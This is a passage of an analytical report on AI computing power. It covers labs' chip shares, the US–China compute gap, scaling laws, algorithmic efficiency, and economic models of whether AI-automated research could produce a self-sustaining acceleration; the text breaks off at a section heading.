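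| Years from the start | Labs' share if the world triples yearly | Labs' share if the world grows 2.5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100%, impossible |
| 5 | 84% | Over 100%, impossible |

The starting share is realistic, since Epoch's medians for the two labs add up to 18% of the world's stock if that is 16 million H100e, or 24% if it is 12 million. Once the labs use nearly all of the stock, their computing can grow only as fast as the stock does. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to roughly triple its spending annually, even with chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year (4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1). With spending already near $1 trillion a year, Epoch thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

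The limit is probably well below 100%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power and need much of it for search, advertising and their own labs. But a lab that earns more from each chip than the chip's owner does can pay the owner to give it up. SpaceX, for example, built Colossus 1 for its own models and now rents it to Anthropic.

The labs' growth may also slow before they run out of chips to take over from other users. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025. With chips doing about 40% more work per watt each year, its computing power would have grown about 3.5-fold a year, slightly slower than before. Slower growth would delay the point at which the labs run out of chips to take over, but OpenAI would still be growing faster than the industry.

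### Training, experiments and inference

OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and development (training and experiments) and inference, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, research and development got a larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs for released models. A lab needs many smaller runs to find out which ideas work before it commits to a large one.

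*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates the split from more recent figures in Anthropic's prospectus.

| Anthropic's spending on computing ($ billion) | January-June 2025 | January-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
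| Total | 2.33 | 8.95 |

At least 66% of the 2026 total went to training, research and internal use. Not all of this was research, because internal use includes Anthropic's employees running Claude for ordinary work. The filing also doesn't separate training from experiments.

In the short run, a lab's customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Suppose a lab has one million H100e and uses half for inference. If its customers' needs grow by 50% before new capacity arrives, serving them all takes 750,000 H100e and halves the amount left for research, from 500,000 to 250,000. Labs can't easily avoid this by buying more, because they have to guess demand well in advance. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12-18 months ahead. In an April memo, OpenAI called computing "a product constraint".

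A lab can also leave customer demand unmet, as Anthropic evidently did to protect its research. Its revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods in the table, but its spending on serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, and their share of its computing budget fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. Higher prices, more efficient models and better use of its chips presumably explain much of the gap between revenue growth and spending growth. But Anthropic also says that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, which means it was turning away business while two-thirds of its computing budget went elsewhere.

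OpenAI's research capacity did not shrink when it shifted toward inference. Even if it had used all its chips for research and development at the end of 2024, half of its stock a year later would have provided more than twice as much capacity. Serving customers reduces research capacity mainly when a lab's total capacity stops growing quickly, which would happen if the labs reached the limit described above.

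Some inference capacity can't be moved to research. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI estimates that these chips could increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, but leaves them out of its figures.

### The United States and China

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That is a little under a tenth of the world's stock, if the stock reaches about 49 million by the end of 2026. The estimate includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about one million H100e rented from foreign clouds. The institute expects the Chinese total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of it.

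In the spring, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had estimated a lower total of about 2.7 million H100e, also by adding up chips and cloud access. Several months of growth probably explain much of the gap. A second ChinaTalk analysis started from the computing that China's AI services need, which it put at a minimum of 558,000 H100e, and divided that by an assumed 20% utilization of the whole fleet to get 2.8 million. The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence, because the analysis's plausible range for utilization, 10–30%, would give totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

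The gap in spending is similar in size. Goldman Sachs projected 2026 capex of about $764 billion for the five American hyperscalers and $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The Chinese figure is well above the $40 billion a year that Alibaba's and ByteDance's older plans implied. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute alone much higher, at about 16 to 1.

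The gap exists partly because American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its most capable chips in China. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to export the H200, an older Hopper chip, if the seller shows that American buyers won't go short and the Chinese buyer meets security conditions. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules, according to the Institute for Progress. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Both organizations argue for strict controls, but a simple calculation also gives a large increase. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would add about two-thirds to China's 4.6 million H100 equivalents.

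The controls have a large gap, because a Chinese company that can't buy a chip can often rent the same chip in a foreign data center. The Institute for Progress expects such rentals to reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, and wants the US government to restrict them. Chinese regulators have also restricted foreign chips, by telling new data centers that receive state money to use only domestic ones, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

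Domestic chips can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the controls also cover. As Chinese production grows, Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia 99 times as much computing power as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

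Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates the shortage. In November 2026, Epoch estimated its capacity at 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch estimated the site's power capacity from satellite images, as it does for American sites, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. Estimates based on the site's substation and backup generators gave similar power figures. The mix of chips is less certain because it isn't visible in satellite images.

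Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of Horinger's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, 18% of Colossus 2's. Horinger therefore has less than half as much computing power per watt as Colossus 2. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so construction was not unusually slow. Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now. Horinger is only one site, however, and it doesn't use the foreign chips that China's total depends on heavily.

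China has much less trouble with electricity. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued on a podcast that China could make up for weaker chips by linking many more of them, because "energy's free". ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China can't make enough of the weaker chips either. This is convincing for now. Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, so China could afford to use 2.5 times as much power for the same work, but extra power doesn't produce more chips or HBM. If Chinese chip production grows quickly, the spare electricity will become an advantage.

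Software also limits what Chinese chips can do. Epoch AI describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. The AI developer DeepSeek seems to fit this pattern. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference, not training, according to TechNode (2026). At the speed Epoch assumes for that chip, they would add roughly 80,000 H100e, about as much as Horinger has today. The site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, but the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

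## What additional computing power does for AI capabilities

Developers can use extra computing power to train a larger model on more text, give a model more practice at solving problems, or let it work longer on each question. The first approach has the longest track record. Researchers describe its effects with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from the resources used to train it.

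### The Chinchilla formula

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers call this stage pre-training, and the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

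L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra error from too small a model, and the third is the extra error from too little text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

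In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much computing power as training the older Gopher, which was four times larger but used only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

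The table shows the formula's results for Chinchilla's size and data, and then for ten times as much computing power. Both use the original estimates (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849).

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.085 | 0.058 |
| Error from limited text | 0.142 | 0.102 |
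| Reducible error | 0.227 | 0.160 |
| Total loss, including E of 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.85 |

A tenfold increase in computing power cuts the reducible error by about 30%, but the total loss by less than 4%. Another tenfold increase would remove 30% of the remaining reducible error, so each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and removes less error. After three steps, or 1,000 times the computing power, about a third of the reducible error would remain.

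The original estimates were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, imply that ten times the computing power cuts the reducible error by 34%. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. The original estimates implied an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected formula gives about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla and supports the team's practical advice.

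Extrapolating the formula is riskier. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power widened between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted. Many companies also deliberately train small models on far more text than the 20-token ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The savings justify the extra training cost if enough people use the model.

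### From lower error to useful ability

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any particular skill. A model can predict the words of a proof well and still get the one crucial step wrong. Two models with the same loss can also differ greatly in usefulness if one has had better training after pretraining.

Test scores don't rise in proportion to computing power either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It found that ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, after allowing for the developer and release period. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 5% only to 10%, and one of 95% only to 98%. Steady underlying improvement can therefore look slow, then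 sudden, then finished on a single test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) partly solves this problem by combining many tests into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model's predicted score is an S-shaped function of a × (C − D), where a depends on the benchmark, and is 50% when C equals D. Models that never took the same test can then be compared on one scale.

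Each time training compute grows by a given factor, capability on this scale rises by roughly the same number of points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase, or about 15 points for a tenfold one. But a single number hides specialization, as when Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required understanding images. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also acknowledges that scaling can't be used to predict when a model will start to make progress on a task it has never managed at all.

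### Practice and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming, and training makes it more likely to use the approaches that worked. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers can therefore also use more computing power at run time, by letting the model reason for longer.

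Both depend on earlier pre-training. RL can't teach a model anything if every attempt fails. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that RL began to work partly because the underlying models had become good enough to succeed sometimes.

Ho and Berg at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that switching from conventional to reasoning models improved capabilities as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have, though at a much higher cost per answer. The effect of the next tenfold increase in compute is harder to predict because most developers haven't published scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

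Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison between the newer uses of compute and pre-training. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used about ten times as much training compute and run-time reasoning for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Ho's team scored o3 0.23 units higher than o1 on their original scale, where ten times the pre-training compute adds about 0.39. The tenfold increase in both newer uses therefore raised the score about 60% as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training would have, or 50-80% given the uncertainty in the 0.39 figure. Other changes between the two models may have contributed.

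Figures that Cunningham and colleagues took from older research imply that using ten times the computing power for run-time reasoning alone adds about 8-15 ECI points, which is half to all of the gain from ten times the training compute. They warn that this estimate combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these gains are costly. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, a reasoning model's score rises steadily only if the number of tokens it writes grows exponentially. The model without RL scores only slightly below what this trend predicts for the number of tokens it writes, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from writing more. A developer pays for pre-training once but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

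Ord also compared the charts that OpenAI published for o1 on a mathematics exam. By his reading, RL compute had to grow about 10,000-fold to raise the score as much as a 100-fold increase in run-time compute did. That works out at roughly 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, compared with 30 for run-time compute. Expanding RL added little to the cost of training while RL was a small part of it. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

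One reply is that companies found pre-training worth paying for despite similar diminishing returns. In pre-training, cutting reducible error by 30% also takes ten times the computing power. Customers can limit the cost of long reasoning by using it only for problems that justify the expense, and developers can train cheaper models on its best results.

A second reply is that costs fall quickly. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by a factor of about 3.2 a year for models that anyone can download. Better hardware cuts it by a further factor of 1.3 a year. Together they would offset the cost of a tenfold increase in reasoning in about 1.6 years. The estimate for algorithms is uncertain, so the wait could plausibly be anywhere from one to more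 than three years. Rising GPU rental prices have also reversed the hardware gain for now.

Ord is probably right that the newest capabilities will be expensive at first. His argument is much less informative about what the same task will cost two years later, and that later cost matters more to a company deciding whether a data center will pay for itself.

### Effective compute

Falling prices have two sources, because developers buy better chips and also find ways to do the same work with fewer calculations. The term effective compute covers both:

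effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer uses five times as much physical compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 15-fold. Physical compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Cheaper computing power accounts for only a factor of 1.3 of that growth, and the remaining factor of about 3.8 comes from larger budgets, longer training runs and the use of a larger share of the available chips.

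Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly, from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. A 2024 study of 231 language models, led by Anson Ho, found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates use benchmark scores or prices instead.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
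| Ho's 2024 study | About 3 times (1.8-6.3) | Pre-training loss |
| Price study in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times (1.5-6.8) | Price of a given science score, without hardware gains |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 times | MMLU-Pro scores |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1-50) | Combined benchmark scores |
| Ho's 2026 estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 10 times | All of training |

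The figure for Mertens and colleagues is an annual rate, calculated from their total of 7.5 times over about 1.6 years. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as 60 times a year.

The estimates overlap more than their central values suggest. The lowest covers only pre-training, while the highest in the table also includes RL and other later training, which improved quickly after 2023. Statistical choices also affect the results. The estimate of six times a year depends on how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same, and the researchers had suitable data for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Data from one family gave an estimate of four times a year, and data from another gave 20. A reasonable estimate for pre-training is about three times a year. The rate for all of training is probably higher, but nobody outside the labs can measure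 it well.

### Algorithms that need scale

Treating effective compute as the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency suggests that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if computing power stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against this.

They first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that Ho's 2024 study implied. They removed modern improvements from a small model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the design that dominated language modeling before 2017. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

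They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, grew with scale. It was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the amount of compute developers used in 2023.

| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor |
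|---|---|
| Changing from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| Dividing compute between size and data as Chinchilla did | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both become more valuable as training runs grow. For much smaller training runs, the total gain over the period might be only about 20-fold. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as developers spend more on compute.

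The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. If a company trains ever larger Transformers without changing their design, its algorithms seem to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, but a comparison with the previous year's Transformer shows no improvement.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 training runs used roughly a million times as much compute as the experiments. A small error in the trend would change the factor of 352 considerably, though the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25%. They also didn't test better data or anything invented after 2023. The exact division of the gain is therefore doubtful, but the advantage did grow with scale within the range they measured. Forecasts with slower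 compute growth should also include somewhat slower algorithmic progress.

### What the trend can show

The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since early 2024, according to Epoch AI. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, that is equivalent to effective compute growing tenfold every year. The share that came from training compute depends on how fast training compute grew.

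| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain needed from everything else |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 3.3 times |
| None | 10 times |

"Everything else" includes algorithms, data, RL methods and longer reasoning. The long-term trend in training compute supports the first row. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so the second row could be more accurate for recent models.

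The amount of effective compute that a one-point gain represents matters just as much. Ho and colleagues estimated a weaker effect of compute on capability, so effective compute had to grow about 26-fold a year to explain the trend up to 2025. They attributed a factor of six to algorithms and the remaining 4.5 or so to compute. Both calculations fit the rising scores, but they differ widely on what caused the rise.

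The pace of improvement also seems to have nearly doubled in Ho's data around April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. The method used is prone to false alarms, and detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. The acceleration is still likely to be real, since the length of tasks that AI can complete also began to grow faster in 2024.

OpenAI's 2025 releases are the best-known exception to the idea that more training compute means a better model. GPT-4.5, released in February, used far more pre-training compute than its predecessors, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that many people found it disappointing. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Ho and colleagues scored it 0.56 units higher. Their central estimate is that achieving this gain with compute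 alone would have taken about 28 times as much, and their full range runs from 16 times to more than 100.

GPT-5 still needed computing power beyond its final training run. The score is for its "high" setting, which uses more run-time reasoning. OpenAI also needed compute for experiments, and its capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in 2025. In 2024 its final training runs used only about 10% of its research and development compute, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The GPT-5 case is therefore strong evidence that the size of a training run is a poor guide to a model's capabilities, but it gives little reason not to invest in computing capacity.

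Correlations across many models have similar limits. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80-90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, but only 32% of the differences among all 809 models. They also found that two models from the same company can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. Their results show that compute is a good predictor of which models will be near the top, but not what would happen if a company changed only its compute, because companies with the most compute usually have more researchers and better data too.

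The frontier comparison probably overstates compute's contribution to recent progress. The best early model in the sample is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best late model. At the usual rate of five times a year, frontier compute would have grown only about 14-fold over that period. With that growth and the 7.5-fold gain from shared algorithms, compute would account for about 56% of the growth in effective compute. The sample also ends in March 2025, and its compute estimates are based on model size and training tokens, so it provides little evidence about RL or run-time reasoning.

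A better test compares models of different sizes that share the same data and algorithms. Chinchilla's experiments did this and leave little doubt that more compute lowers the loss. Ho's team made the same comparison for capability using the Llama families, but had only 12 models, all from one company. More compute clearly helps, but how much of the recent progress it explains is still very uncertain.

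### Data as something money buys

The Chinchilla formula also shows why companies can't spend all their money on chips. Suppose Chinchilla's developers had ten times the computing power but no new text, so they could only make the model bigger. By the original estimates, the reducible error would fall by 20%, compared with 30% if they could also add text. Even an infinitely large model could remove only 37% of it, because the rest comes from the limited amount of text.

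Training datasets for general-purpose models have recently grown about 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but the supply of good human writing on the public web is limited. Developers therefore increasingly pay for data. They hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write examples and judge models' answers. They also buy or build practice environments, such as a simulated office or a broken piece of software, where a model can attempt a task and a program can check the result. These environments are mainly useful for reinforcement learning.

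Synthetic data is training data generated by models. A developer can have a model attempt a mathematics problem 100 times, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. This turns computing power into data, so a shortage of human text doesn't have to stop training from growing. The method works best when answers are easy to check, as with a sum or a program that can be run, and less well when they are hard for a computer to judge, such as whether a legal strategy was wise.

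Better data may already explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and Beren argues that it explains most of it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, reports an experiment in which Patel and Han compared two kinds of improvement. One replaced GPT-2's 2019 design with that of a recent open model, OLMo-2. The other replaced a 2019 dataset of about nine billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to, with modern datasets built by using trained filters to select the most useful text. On a simple reading of the results, better data contributed most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

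Gundlach and colleagues urge caution, citing a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although the creators of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. The two explanations can both be partly right, because newer datasets may have improved more than older ones did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that better data and scale-dependent algorithms may explain much of the measured gain, and that earlier studies mostly ignored both.

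If data is that important, a lab can't match a rival just by buying the same number of chips. Data costs much less than computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reportedly puts labs' spending on human-made data in the single-digit billions of dollars, though few other estimates exist, while OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. But a lab can't always get the data quickly, even if it has the money. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how a lab that wants better results in one programming language, or one niche of finance, may have to find or generate large amounts of data just for that area.

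Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not prevent it. It examines the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The delay should be shortest in programming and mathematics, where models can produce and check much of their own practice material. It is likely to be longer in jobs where mistakes become clear only months later, however much computing power a lab has.

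## Whether AI that does AI research changes the pace

Until about 2024, human researchers produced nearly all algorithmic progress, and labs could add researchers only slowly. AI agents now do part of this work. If they could do nearly all of it, a lab could add the equivalent of thousands of researchers by running more copies of a model, and better algorithms might arrive much faster than new chips. But researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power that extra copies don't supply. Investors in data centers need to know whether better software will soon multiply what existing chips can do or whether the supply of chips will still limit progress.

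### Researchers and experiments

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labor (human or AI), and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or trying ideas on small models first. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power caps research effort, no matter how much labor is added.

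Suppose a lab has ten times as much labor but the same computing power. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5, and research effort rises to:

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and it rises only to:

1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10) = 1.8

| Labor, with computing power fixed | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
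| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

In the second case, once labor is abundant, research effort can grow only as fast as the computing power for experiments. Automating research would then make chips more valuable to a lab, because they would be the only input still in short supply.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and ideas usually get harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes both effects in a model where AI can fully replace human researchers. The result depends on σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. If σ is above 1, software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, as long as the returns to research outweigh the growing difficulty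 of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, it can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### What labs' past choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing power can easily substitute for researchers, labs should have responded by using much more of it per employee.

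By the first measure, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with a 2.6% rise in computing power per employee, which puts σ at 2.58. The second measure counts the experiments a lab can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

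The answers differ between the two measures because the price of computing power fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose, even relative to wages, as the largest models grew quickly. Labs bought more computing power as it got cheaper, but they also kept paying for frontier-scale experiments as those got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without them.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs that year. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant,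 but such a large error in the only year with data gives little reason to trust the assumption for other years. The first estimate depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power. When they used a different method, σ fell from above the critical value of 1 to 0.89.

Which version is right depends on whether small experiments predict what works at large scale. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they often don't. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so a lab that tested only small models would have badly underestimated it. Other improvements, such as faster code for running a model, take much less computing power to check. σ therefore probably varies with the kind of research and is lowest for new model designs.

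Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there are plausible ways around both the shortage of experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. For example, better algorithms could reduce the computing power each experiment needs. This helps only if the effective size of the largest models stays the same. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also increase that size, so a lab can still run only the same number of experiments at the largest scale.

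### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues model the whole loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, this happens when:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

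They estimate the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains from a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. The second term therefore has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

The actual gain in productivity seems to be lower than 15% per ECI point. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey for the system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. At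 15% per point, staff would have become about nine times as productive.

Feedback below the threshold still amplifies the effect of other investment. At 9% per point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. An extra 1% of research effort would lead to another 0.56% through better AI, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. If staff are only twice as productive, the total would be 1.4%. On these assumptions, a lab that buys more computing power for research eventually gets 1.4 to 2.3 times the improvement in algorithms that it would get without AI's help.

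The finding that feedback is too weak depends heavily on the first term. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to 7% per point and the feedback exceeds it. But research inputs have probably been growing faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, the gain would have been 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

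Their model also allows a shortage of any of five inputs to weaken the feedback.

| Input | How a shortage could slow research |
|---|---|
| Human labor | AI can't do some essential part of the work, such as judging which ideas are promising |
| Computing power for experiments | Ideas arrive faster than a lab can test them |
| Computing power for inference | A lab can't run enough AI researchers |
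| Data | New capabilities need examples that the lab doesn't have |
| Computing power for training | New algorithms work well only in larger models |

Three of the five are uses of the same chips. A lab can move chips between them, but running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments. More data centers would ease all three shortages, and revenue from better models helps pay for new ones. This second loop is slower than the first because data centers take time to build.

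AI could also speed up research only temporarily. It may greatly improve one part of the training process and then have little left to improve there. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress could also speed up mainly in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, and less in the broader skills that most customers pay for.

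A second model, published on October 27, 2026, gives a higher chance of self-sustaining acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because automating more tasks with the same chips leaves fewer AI researchers for each task. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and the threshold for each is 1. Both passed the threshold in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%.

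The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, so it isn't a probability, as the paper notes. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so its result is most relevant if Whitfill and Wu's first version is right and labor can largely replace experiments.

### What the labs measure

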